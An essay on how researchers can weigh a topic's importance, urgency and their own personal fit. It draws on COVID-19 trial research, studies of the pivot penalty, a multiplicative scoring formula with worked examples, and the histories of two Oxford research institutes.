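Some doctors and researchers thought the COVID-19 emergency justified weaker evidence. *Obstacles and Considerations Related to Clinical Trial Research During the COVID-19 Pandemic* rejects this view, known as "research exceptionalism", because patients and doctors need reliable answers in a pandemic as much as at any other time. It adds that large numbers of new patients can help a randomised trial finish quickly.

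Speed still matters, but we can weigh it against reliability. Suppose a quick study would take one month and have a 10% chance of giving a reliable answer, while a careful study would take three months and have an 80% chance. If an answer is worth 90 units after one month and 70 after three, the quick study has an expected value of 9 units and the careful one 56. The quick study would be better only if the answer lost more than seven eighths of its value in the extra two months.

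A sense of urgency can lead researchers astray if they overlook the harm a quick study can do. If people must make a decision next month, a careful study that takes three months can't help them, and a rough estimate may be much better than a guess. But a quick study may be worse than none if its unreliable answer persuades doctors to use a harmful drug, or if it takes patients away from the careful study.

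Researchers can also save time on parts of a method that hardly affect the answer. In RECOVERY, patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving. Hiding the treatment matters a great deal when patients report how they feel, but less when researchers are counting deaths. Hutchinson and colleagues counted a late-stage trial as well designed only if it hid the treatment, so RECOVERY would have failed their test, and their estimate that only 30% of the early trials were informative may be somewhat too low. The RECOVERY researchers also cut paperwork, but they kept random assignment and a large number of patients, without which they couldn't have answered their question.

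### Protecting slow work from a series of emergencies

Urgent research takes people away from slower work that may matter more in the end. A short interruption often does little harm. If a foundational result would bring 10 units of benefit a year, delaying it by six months loses 5 units, so a researcher who could do 20 units of good on an urgent problem in that time should probably switch. But if the interruption breaks up a team and delays the result by three years, the loss is 30 units, and the researcher should stay.

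Researchers also have to be able to do the urgent work well. Scientists who moved into COVID-19 research from distant fields tended to receive fewer citations, an effect known as the pivot penalty.

Even when each interruption is worthwhile, a long series of them can prevent people from ever doing the slow work. Suppose a team can do 10 units of good a year on urgent problems, or spend five years developing better methods and then do 20 units a year. After seven years, the team would have done 70 units of good by working on urgent problems, but only 40 by developing the methods first. After ten years, either plan would have produced 100 units. After 20 years, the urgent work would have produced 200 units and the better methods 300.

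Setting aside foundational work is easiest to accept when a real deadline will arrive before that work could produce results, or when people can resume it later without much damage. It is harder to accept when emergencies keep coming and the foundational work would help with all of them. A field usually has enough people to do both urgent and foundational work, even if one team doesn't.

The successful COVID-19 trials depended on slow preparation. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* says that RECOVERY and similar trials benefited from existing research networks and adaptable pandemic plans. REMAP-CAP's organisers had written a pandemic appendix in advance as part of their original plan. In 2019, writing it would have seemed less urgent than almost all their other work.

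Woodcock has since proposed a "national clinical trial capacity stockpile" for the United States, a network of community clinics ready to test treatments in the next emergency. A network that sat idle would lose its staff and skills, so she wants it to run studies of chronic and neglected diseases in the meantime.

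## How much should a researcher's own skills count?

A network of clinics can train its staff for the next emergency, but a researcher choosing a topic this year has to start with the skills they already have, and they might be bad at answering the most urgent question. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* treats skill as a multiplier:

total impact = average impact of an option × personal fit

Personal fit is how productive a person would be at some work in the long term, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to do it. Someone with a fit of 2 would be twice as productive as that average.

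Suppose a typical researcher would do 100 units of good a year on one topic and 40 on another. A biologist would be half as productive as the typical researcher on the first topic and twice as productive on the second, so she would do 50 units on the first or 80 on the second. She should choose the second topic, even though a typical researcher would do more good on the first.

Students can easily overestimate their fit by comparing themselves with their classmates instead of with those who will become academics. A student who ranks 25th in a graduate class of 100 may feel well above average, but if the best 50 become academics, the student would be in the middle of that group, with a fit of about 1.

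The formula also gives the good someone does in a post, rather than the difference they make by taking it. If a typical researcher would otherwise have had the post, the biologist adds 80 − 40 = 40 units of good on the second topic. On the first, she does 50 units where the typical researcher would have done 100, so she makes things worse unless that researcher finds something equally useful to do.

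Fit matters less when the options differ enormously in importance. If the first topic were a hundred times as important as the second, the biologist should choose it despite being half as good at it as other people. 80,000 Hours therefore often advises people to find some high-impact options first, and then to choose between them by fit.

### Why a few people produce so much

One reason 80,000 Hours gives so much weight to fit is that a few people in each field do a large share of the work. It quotes a study of expert performance in which the most prolific tenth of contributors made about half of all contributions, and the least productive half made about 15%. On average, someone in the top tenth therefore contributed about 17 times as much as someone in the bottom half. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) cites similar results for scientists. The top tenth produced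 about half of Poland's publications throughout three decades, and about half of those in 11 European research systems.

A researcher who produces 17 times as much as another isn't necessarily 17 times as able. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) points out that a lottery has very unequal results even though every ticket has the same chance. Similarly, two equally good researchers may choose equally promising questions, and one question may turn out to be far easier.

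Small differences in skill can also multiply. If a project's value is the product of how well each of five stages is done, a researcher who does each stage 20% better gets a result worth 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times as much. Success then brings money, colleagues and attention, which lead to more success, a process sociologists call cumulative advantage. Kwiek and Roszka note that this can't explain why scientists differ at the start of their careers, so some people may be superb from the beginning.

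Citations probably exaggerate the differences further. A reader of *How much does performance differ between people* argued that research citations are a winner-takes-most market, because people keep citing the same paper even if it is only slightly better than others.

Real differences in ability help a researcher choose a topic only if the researcher can predict them. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a review of a century of research on how employers select staff. Structured interviews, the best method, had a correlation of 0.42 with later performance and accounted for about 18% of the variation in it. The match between a candidate's interests and the job had a correlation of 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. Success in science may be somewhat more predictable. According to 80,000 Hours, scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school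 students, predict how much people later publish, and scientists' early performance predicts their lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

But this evidence compares different people, whereas someone choosing a topic needs to know how their own productivity would vary between topics. If a mathematician would be ten times as productive as her colleagues in every field, her talent gives her no reason to prefer one field to another. Studies of people who change topic are more useful.

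### What happens when researchers change topic

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work in 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal, and compared this with the journals the author's papers had cited over the previous three years:

distance = 1 − (sum of new count × old count for each journal) ÷ (length of new list × length of old list)

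The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The distance is 0 if a new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's recent papers, and 1 if it cites none of the journals they cited.

Suppose a biologist's recent papers cited a cell biology journal 30 times and a cancer journal 40 times. Her new paper cites the cancer journal 4 times and a virology journal 3 times. Only the cancer journal is on both lists, so the sum of the products is 4 × 40 = 160. The vector lengths are √(4² + 3²) = 5 for the new paper and √(30² + 40²) = 50 for the earlier ones, so the distance is 1 − 160/(5 × 50) = 0.36. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology classes instead of journals.

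They then checked which papers were among the 5% most cited for their field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% reached this level, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. This drop, called the pivot penalty, appeared in nearly all fields and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. Patents showed a similar pattern. People who moved further from their earlier work also had more trouble getting their new work published, and their patents had less impact on the market.

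Researchers may change topic because their old work is going badly, in which case the move itself might not cause the fall. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at moves that followed unexpected events. When a journal retracts a study, scientists who were building on it may have to work on something else. The COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists towards a new subject. Hill and colleagues found a substantial penalty in both cases.

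Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) describes a comparison of 83,000 COVID-19 papers with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, probably because so many people were working on the disease. But the further researchers had moved from their previous work to study it, the less impact their papers had. The urgency of the subject did not remove the disadvantage of being new to it.

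### Is an urgent topic still worth the move?

Suppose the good a researcher does is proportional to their chance of writing a highly cited paper. Moving from the closest group to the furthest would reduce that chance by a factor of about 3.4 (7.4 ÷ 2.2). The move would still be worthwhile if a highly cited paper on the new topic did more than 3.4 times as much good as one on the old topic. Topics can easily differ by more than that, and most moves are much smaller than this one.

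But the good that research does isn't proportional to citations. A report that persuades a health ministry to stock the right vaccine may get hardly any, while hundreds of researchers may cite a method that never helps a patient. How much a move reduces the value of someone's work depends on why their citations fall. Hill and colleagues found evidence that researchers leave behind expertise, reputation and professional contacts when they move. A minister can still use a good paper that others overlook because they have never heard of its author, but the results may be wrong if the author has misunderstood the subject.

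*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warns that many people who wrote about the disease may have lacked the right background, and that such hasty research may not be valid. Researchers who move to an urgent topic therefore have less reason to worry about losing citations than about making mistakes an expert would catch. They can reduce that risk by asking experts to check their work.

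*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports a review of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper. Kao and Reinstein organised the review for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The single reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the findings, but thought the paper had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations, such as changes in journals' preferences and in when researchers receive credit, and questioned measuring distance by journals rather than fields.

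Using cited journals to measure a change of topic could mislead in either direction. A chemist who takes up a completely new question may keep citing the same general chemistry journals, while one who continues an old project may start citing a journal founded last year. Such errors would make the results less precise, but they would have to be correlated with citation counts in a particular way to create such a large penalty.

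The concern about timing matters more for someone planning a long career. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the researcher's previous three years of work, so someone who stays with a new topic soon stops counting as having moved. The penalty therefore mostly describes the first few papers after a move. Suppose a newcomer is 40% as productive as before in the first year, 70% in the second and fully productive from then on. She averages 55% of her old productivity over two years, but 91% over ten. Her early difficulties matter a great deal if people need an answer within two years, but she has time to learn if they need it in ten.

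*The independence paradox in scientific careers (2024)* gives some support for expecting later work to do better. It followed young scientists' work on their mentors' topics and on new topics of their own. The new topics brought the least impact at first, but after more than 20 years the total impact of work on them had overtaken that of work on the mentors' main topics. These are running totals, so the scientists may have just written more papers on the new topics over time. Twenty years is also too long to wait for answers to many urgent questions.

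### Moving early, or with the right colleagues

People who change fields at the start of their careers seem to lose less. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from that of their last degree. After allowing for grades and other differences, an average-sized move reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a typical 15%. Students who had made such a move were also about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time.

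However, students who had changed subject published about as much early on as other students, and their papers were cited about as often. The admissions committee may have accepted only the most promising people from other subjects, so this doesn't show that changing subject has no effect on research. Some evidence also suggested that a reference from someone in the new field could remove about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions, but the main test was too imprecise to confirm it. A student who wants to move to an urgent field could start by doing a small project with someone who works there.

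Established researchers can also get help from colleagues. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, distinguishes experience, which is how much someone has worked on a topic, from specialisation, which is how far they have concentrated on it. For example, a postdoctoral researcher whose five papers are all about heart transplants is more specialised than a professor who has written 25 papers about heart transplants and 25 about other things, but the professor has more experience of the topic.

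Across nearly a million biomedical papers, teams with more experience of a paper's topic were more likely to produce a highly cited paper. Specialisation was also linked to high citation counts, but much more weakly. If experience causes the success, years spent on another subject do little harm once someone has learned the new one. A newcomer can also join a team that already has the experience. Alnor's measure adds up the earlier work of everyone on the team, so a newcomer working with three experts would score far higher than the same person working alone.

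Earlier studies that Alnor reviews suggest a similar approach. Computer scientists with the most impact worked on many subjects over their careers, but on only one or two at a time. Biomedical researchers did best when they concentrated on a few subjects in each three-year period and changed subjects between periods. That pattern would suit someone who wants to respond to new deadlines without starting again every few months.

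Researchers can switch to an urgent topic more easily if they change only part of their work. The RECOVERY trial's researchers studied a new disease but already knew how to run a large trial. If two topics are equally urgent, an expert on clinical trials keeps more useful knowledge by moving to a new disease than by moving to vaccine chemistry.

### When staying is a risk too

The pivot penalty compares changing topics with staying on the old one, but the old topic may lose its value. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. Late in 2012, a program called AlexNet made a breakthrough in image recognition using deep learning, a method based on neural networks with many layers. Deep learning soon replaced many older methods.

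From 2013 on, researchers whose papers stayed closer to their earlier work published more, but their papers had less impact. Each extra 10 points on a 100-point similarity scale was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation ranking almost two percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year. The loss of impact was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. The declining popularity of old topics explained only about a fifth of the loss.

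The effect is fairly small, and another of Bao and colleagues' tests was less clear. In 926 matched pairs of similar researchers, those who stayed closer to their old work ranked only about one percentile point lower, which could have been due to chance. These researchers all stayed within machine learning, whereas the largest moves in Hill and colleagues' data probably crossed between fields. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers do best to move with their field when it changes quickly, and should expect a larger penalty for leaving it.

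An essay in Undark (2025) goes further, saying the penalty feels "deeply anti-intellectual" because many of the most exciting developments in science came from people who explored beyond their own field. It also notes that these examples don't describe the average person who changes fields. The essay makes a better case for universities to support researchers who change fields than for any particular researcher to expect a breakthrough.

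### Who should work on what?

Personal fit compares one person with the others likely to do the same work. A group also has to consider comparative advantage, which depends on what each person would give up by doing one job instead of another. Suppose Ana and Ben could do these amounts of good in a year:

| | Forecasting pandemics | Designing vaccine policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 10 |
| Ben | 9 | 2 |

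Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, and she would do the most good in forecasting. But if each job has room for only one person and Ana does the forecasting, Ben has to design policy, and together they do 12 + 2 = 14 units of good. If they swap, they do 10 + 9 = 19. Ana loses only 2 units by moving to policy, while Ben gains 7 by moving to forecasting. Ana therefore has a comparative advantage in policy.

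Without the limit of one person per job, both people could work on forecasting and produce 12 + 9 = 21 units, with nobody on vaccine policy, as long as the second person were just as useful there. Comparative advantage matters most when a second person on a topic adds much less than the first, or when every topic has to be covered.

The benefit of switching topics also depends on how other people respond. If Ana moves to policy but Ben never hears about the forecasting job, her move loses 2 units and gains nothing. A research group can avoid this by agreeing on who does what. Someone choosing alone, in a field of thousands, can usually only look for topics that similar people are neglecting. For example, an experienced lawyer among AI researchers may do more good by studying regulation than by becoming an average programmer, even if programming seems more urgent, because few of the others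 could do the legal work.

### Can people learn to care about a topic?

Researchers who find a topic interesting tend to work on it for longer and with more energy, so interest is one cause of good fit. 80,000 Hours says it would almost never encourage someone to pursue a career they dislike, because success usually takes years or decades and few people will keep going that long. But a researcher who has already allowed for interest when estimating their fit shouldn't count it again. They may also want to enjoy their work for its own sake, which is a separate reason to choose a topic that interests them.

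This advice can hold even though interests correlate only weakly with job performance, because the correlation describes people already doing a job. Those who couldn't stand the job may have left or never applied, so the figure probably understates how much a strong dislike would matter. The weak correlation is still a good reason not to choose between two tolerable topics just because one sounds more exciting.

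People disagree about how much researchers can become interested in a topic they chose for its importance. In its newer career guide, 80,000 Hours argues that people mostly build their abilities rather than discover them, and suggests asking "What could I become good at?" It also says that feeling competent is vital to enjoying a job. If so, someone who chooses an unfamiliar topic because it is urgent may come to enjoy it as they improve. Pierson's fellow students had worked in only a few areas before choosing a doctoral project, so they could hardly have known everything they might enjoy.

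Others, like Gowers, give more weight to temperament. Someone who loves problems with a definite solution may always find a vague question about government policy frustrating, no matter how important they think it is. Success stories can't settle the disagreement, because people who never came to care about their new topic are more likely to have left it.

Both sides may be partly right, because researchers can be interested in a subject or in a kind of work. A statistician who enjoys finding errors in data may be as happy studying pandemics as studying galaxies, but miserable if she has to spend her days negotiating with officials. 80,000 Hours says that the best predictor of job satisfaction is how engaging people find their work from hour to hour. Before making a large commitment, it recommends small tests, such as talking to people in the field and then doing a project that takes one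 to four weeks. A project of that length can show what the daily work is like, but is probably too short to show whether someone will come to love the subject.

Interest matters most for work that takes many years. Suppose a researcher could do 10 units of good a year on an important topic that bores her, but would give up after three years. On a topic she enjoys, she would do 6 units a year for ten years. Over the decade, the boring topic yields 30 units and the enjoyable one 60. But if people need the results within three years, she would do more good on the boring topic, which yields 30 units in that time compared with 18 for the enjoyable one.

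## How can importance, urgency and skill be combined into one choice?

A researcher who has estimated each topic's importance and urgency, and their own fit for it, still has to put the estimates together. One way is to multiply them:

score = importance × chance that nobody else will answer in time × progress per year of work × personal fit

This combination is new, and nobody has tested it on real choices. Its factors of importance, progress and fit come from 80,000 Hours, and the chance that nobody else will answer the question comes from arguments by Bostrom, Ord and Cotton-Barratt about what other researchers will do.

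- Importance can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for every topic.
- The chance that nobody else will answer in time is the probability that the question will still be open when people need the answer, if this researcher leaves it alone. Most of a topic's urgency enters the score here.
- Progress per year is how likely a typical researcher would be to find the answer with a year's work, or what share of it they would find.
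- Personal fit compares this researcher with the typical one.

In *Should we consider urgency as a factor of cause*, an online discussion, one contributor doubted that urgency could be added to the usual three tests, because the result must still be good done per extra person or dollar. But urgency expressed as a probability has no units, so multiplying by it doesn't change the units of the result. Good done per answer, multiplied by answers per year of work, still gives good done per year of work. Another contributor suggested discounting a problem by the chance that somebody else will solve it or that it will go away, which is much the same idea.

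The score is also a version of V × (p₁ − p₀), the value of an answer multiplied by how much the researcher raises the chance of having it in time. The researcher makes a difference only when everyone else fails, so the increase is the probability that the others fail multiplied by the probability that the researcher succeeds in those cases.

Questions that other researchers would leave unanswered may be unusually hard. Suppose a question is equally likely to be easy or impossible, and other groups will certainly answer it if it is easy. A newcomer would add nothing by working on it, even though there is a 50% chance that the others will leave it unanswered, because they will do so only if it is impossible. Researchers should therefore estimate how much progress they would make assuming that others have tried and failed.

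### Counting each thing once

A contributor to *Should we consider urgency as a factor of cause* quotes Ord's reasons in *The Precipice* for dealing with earlier risks first, including that later risks will probably attract more resources and are harder to see clearly now. The extra resources lower the chance that a question about a later risk will go unanswered, and the difficulty of seeing the risk clearly lowers progress per year. If a score already includes both effects, reducing it again because the risk is far away would count them twice.

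It is also easy to count the people already working on a problem twice. 80,000 Hours measures solvability by what doubling the resources would achieve. If doubling a field of 50 people would solve 10% of a problem, each newcomer adds about 0.2%. That figure is low partly because 50 people already work there. If it is used for progress per year, the chance that others will answer the question should therefore include only people who will join later. Similarly, a newcomer's inexperience already lowers their fit, so it shouldn't lower progress per year as well.

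"Nobody else" must also cover the researcher's own later self. One contributor to the same discussion imagines two buttons, of which a person can press one each year. Button A does 1 unit of good and works only this year. Button B does 2 units and works this year or next. Pressing A and then B does 3 units of good, while pressing B first does only 2, because A won't work next year. Leaving B this year loses nothing if the same person will press it next year, so this year B scores 2 × 0 = 0 and A scores 1.

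If a question has no deadline, a researcher can multiply the yearly benefit of having an answer by the number of years sooner their work would provide it, and use the result in place of both importance and the chance that nobody else will answer.

### Three topics compared

Suppose a typical researcher would make equal progress on three topics, so we can set progress per year to 1 for all of them. One researcher's scores might be:

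| Topic | Importance | Chance that nobody else answers in time | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 80% | 1 | 24 |
| C | 60 | 50% | 0.5 | 15 |

A is the most important topic but has the lowest score, because other people will probably answer it. B has less than a third of A's importance but the highest score. C would score 30 for a typical researcher, who has a fit of 1, but this researcher would be only half as productive on it.

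Now suppose the researcher has a fit of 3 for topic A. Its score rises to 30, making it the best choice. Any fit above 2.4 would have put it ahead of B. Urgency works better as a factor in the score than as a filter, because a researcher who started by crossing out every topic that others would probably answer would never have checked their fit for A, and would have lost 6 units of good a year.

### Which mistakes matter most?

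None of these inputs is easy to estimate. Suppose the researcher, whose fit for A is again about 1, thinks the importance of each topic could be half or double the figure in the table. They also give a range for each of the other inputs, and change one input at a time:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the score | 10 | 24 | 15 |
| Importance is half or double | 5–20 | 12–48 | 7.5–30 |
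| Chance is 3–30% for A, 60–95% for B, 30–70% for C | 3–30 | 18–28.5 | 9–21 |
| Fit is 0.7–1.4 for A and B, 0.25–1 for C | 7–14 | 17–34 | 7.5–30 |

Because the score is a product, it depends most on the input with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. For A, that is the chance that nobody else will answer the question. Raising that chance by ten percentage points would double A's score but raise B's only from 24 to 27. The researcher should therefore find out who else is working on A before refining any estimate for B. A would overtake B if its chance of going unanswered were above 24%, and C would overtake B if the researcher's fit for it were above 0.8.

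Real differences can be much larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that factory farming is over a thousand times more neglected than global health, because it receives less than $100 million a year while global health receives about $300 billion. It therefore uses a scale on which two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the points instead of multiplying. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The score limits that weight somewhat, because the chance that nobody else will answer can't exceed 100%, however neglected the field is.

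Assuming equal progress may cause the biggest error. If doubling the work would solve half of one problem but only 1% of another, that fiftyfold difference could easily outweigh everything in the table.

When scores are close, more calculation is unlikely to help because the errors are larger than the gap, but a short trial may. Suppose the researcher's fit for A is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The average of 2 gives A a score of 20, below B's 24. But if a one-month project would reveal the true fit, the researcher could choose A when it scores 30 and B otherwise, averaging 27 units a year. Over two years, going straight to B yields 48 units, while a month's trial followed by 23 months on the better topic yields about 52 on average, even if the trial adds no units itself.

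Real trials are less reliable than this, so the gain would be smaller. The trial also has to take little time and effort, because if two topics are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. If A could never score more than 5, testing it would be pointless.

### From a score to a plan

It helps to start by listing upcoming decisions and their dates. A researcher who studies pandemics might write down that a health ministry will choose its vaccine stockpile in March 2028, and that a parliament will review laboratory safety in 2030. The research has to be ready some time before the decision. The Unjournal's *Global priorities* notes that an economics paper routinely takes two to six years to get from its first presentation to a peer-reviewed journal. A paper first presented in early 2027 would probably miss the ministry's decision if it had to be published in a journal first,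 but a working paper could arrive in time.

Next, the researcher can ask the people who will make each decision what they need to know. Karolina Sarek, in *How to do research that matters*, suggests listing the possible questions in a spreadsheet and asking each decision-maker to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful an answer to each would be. Sarek co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which looks for promising ideas for charities and trains people to start them.

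Her example of a conclusion that didn't fit the decision is golden rice, which scientists modified to provide vitamin A. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration said that the rice had too little beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, to justify a nutritional claim. That was true for Americans, but Sarek says that a typical person in Southeast Asia eats 25 times as much rice, and regulators there needed to know whether golden rice would help their own children.

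The ratings are a good way to find questions whose answers people would use, but they work poorly for problems that nobody has noticed. An official in 2005, for example, would probably have given AI safety a zero. Researchers therefore need to add some questions of their own.

Sarek also recommends deciding in advance to spend the same number of hours investigating each option. She has watched people become excited about a charity idea, lose confidence as they discovered its flaws, and regain it when they found that the alternatives had even more problems. People can underrate the research topic they have studied longest in the same way, because they know its weaknesses best. She thinks curiosity is one reason researchers fail to make these comparisons, since an interesting lead can draw them away from the other options.

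The researcher can estimate whether somebody else will answer the question by asking the most active groups what they plan to do next and looking at which projects funders have recently supported. They should also consider whether AI systems could do the work before the deadline. Then they can test their fit on the two or three best topics.

Finally, the researcher should set a date to review the choice, perhaps in six months, and list the events that would prompt an earlier review. For example, if two rival groups lost their funding and the chance of topic A going unanswered rose from 10% to 30%, its score would triple. Reconsidering every week would be a mistake, though, because a researcher who keeps switching topics never gets past the unproductive first months.

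### Matching questions to people

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, did some of this work for other people in 2022, when he published a list of questions about AI that he thought were both important and actionable. For each one he explained which decisions an answer could change. He also suggested what kind of person might suit different parts of the list:

| Question | What an answer could change | Who might suit it |
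|---|---|---|
| How hard will it be to align AI? | Whether funders promote cooperation or help careful developers move faster | A generalist willing to learn about many approaches to alignment |
| What should a company or government do as it gets close to transformative AI? | How companies and governments prepare now | Someone who can reason about both philosophy and institutions |
| Which early uses of AI will matter most? | Which industries people should join or learn about | Someone interested in economics |

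Karnofsky also asks how funders who care about the long-term future should invest their money. Together they had tens of billions of dollars, and he calculated that one extra percentage point of return a year could easily be worth over $1 billion in ten years. On $10 billion, the extra return is about $100 million a year, so getting the answer two years late would lose about a fifth of its ten-year value.

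Karnofsky estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time on questions like these, so nobody else was likely to answer them soon. The field has grown since, so anyone using the list today should check whether that is still true.

Karnofsky thought very few people were suited to this work, though lack of experience was rarely the reason. He believed a talented and dedicated generalist could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. A reader asked whether the governance questions needed people with experience of governments or AI companies. Karnofsky replied that some exposure was important, if only through conversations with insiders, but that several years inside an institution weren't necessary.

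He suggests testing fit in stages, each taking more time than the last. Someone should first try to picture a full day's work on the question, and stop if they have no idea what they would do. If they can picture it, they should read just enough to get started, then free up a day and see whether they manage two hours of solid work. The next stage is four weeks with about 60 hours of solid work, followed by several months to write a rough draft that makes at least one useful point. He expects most people to stop before the four-week stage, without having left their jobs.

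These tests are a good way to find out whether someone can keep working on a vague question, which many people can't. They are less useful for judging the quality of the work, because a person can happily spend 60 hours on a mistaken theory. Karnofsky relies on feedback from others once there is a draft. Showing rough notes to an expert after the first week would take little time and might save months.

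### Why a group should spread out

If everyone in a group uses the same list and makes the same estimates, they may all choose the same question. Suppose five researchers all have the scores in the first table. Someone with a fit of 1 has a 50% chance of answering a question in a year, and someone with a fit of 0.5 has a 25% chance. Working alone, each researcher would do an expected 12 units of good on B, 7.5 on C or 5 on A, so B is the best choice for each of them.

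If all five work on B independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the group can expect about 23 units. If two work on B, two on C and one on A, the group can expect 18 + 13 + 5 = 36 units. The second total is higher because the extra people on B would mostly find an answer that a colleague would have found anyway.

The group can reach this division if its members choose in turn and recalculate the scores after each choice. Once one person has taken B, the chance that nobody else will answer it falls from 80% to 40%. This halves B's score, so the next person should take C.

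A group should also spread its work because its members may share a mistaken assumption. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2025, told applicants that it worked with several hypotheses about how research leads to change. It considered separately whether a project would help people trying to do the most good and whether it would inspire other academics to study an important issue. A survey article might do little to advance a subject but bring many people into it. If the institute had judged every project by only one standard, it could have missed the best projects by the other.

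Spreading out is a mistake when a project needs a minimum number of people. The Global Priorities Institute was studying how far such thresholds in social and political change undermine the usual preference for neglected problems, according to its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*. Suppose reformers need five studies to persuade a court, and four would achieve nothing. A researcher who joined alone would achieve nothing, but five who agreed to join together might do more good than they could anywhere else.

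### Two institutes in Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute tried to do this kind of work through academic journals. The Future of Humanity Institute, an older Oxford institute, had tried to protect its researchers from academic pressures. Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran for nineteen years.

Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's researchers recognised early on that many worthy topics might be "best left to others, or to the future". They tried to work where their marginal benefit was greatest. By 2016 the institute was looking for critically important, unduly neglected questions where there was some idea of how to make progress. Those conditions are close to three of the factors in the score, but they don't include fit or a date.

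The institute tested researchers' fit by offering contracts of two or three years, and extended perhaps 30% of them. By about 2010 the ethics of human enhancement still interested academics and the public, but its likely effect over the coming years looked small compared with that of AI and global catastrophes, so most of the institute dropped the topic. In the early years, though, researchers had to do some less relevant work to satisfy the terms of their grants, and Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is more valuable than a large sum.

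In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough quotes a former assistant director on the institute's conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which it was part of. The faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

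Ignoring academic fashion was probably only one of the reasons the institute closed. Sandberg admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university, and didn't reorganise well as it grew to about 40 staff. Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated an offensive email about race that he had written in 1996. It concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom told Ough that the university had denied any link between the email and the closure, and had said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

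Whatever its cause, the conflict hindered urgent work. Ough describes how Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at the institute, wanted to expand the project to warn the whole world about a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept the money and hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 to study unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. According to its former home page, it also gave priority to projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce. It told applicants that even an excellent paper would not normally be a high priority if it only added to an existing literature.

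But the institute found it hard to measure whether it was succeeding. In its 2022 update, it said it was relying on crude indicators such as the number of papers, regardless of quality or importance. It had begun to design better ones, but paused when its research manager resigned. It also saw a danger of becoming too "ivory-tower", and planned closer contact with people who make practical decisions. As an example of practical influence, one researcher told readers in a reply that work on when philanthropists should spend their money had prompted the charity Founders Pledge to launch a fund for long-term giving.

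The institute had a fairly clear idea of what it wanted to help achieve within about fifty years. That is a sensible period for changing what universities study, but much too long for a question that people need to answer before transformative AI arrives, if Ord's median date of 2038 is roughly right.

Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as more "academically legible" than the neighbouring Future of Humanity Institute, and mentions that it had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after its neighbour. Its closing page lists its papers, 20 workshops and the universities its trainees went on to, but gives no reason for the closure. We therefore can't tell from these two cases whether publishing in journals helps such an institute survive.

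We also can't tell from these two accounts how much good either institute did, because neither estimates when others would have taken up the same topics. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and says that for many topics, outside associates did most of the work of building the field.

The accounts give clearer evidence about where to base urgent work. The AI governance team was the largest at the Future of Humanity Institute when it left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sandberg says has had great success as an independent organisation.
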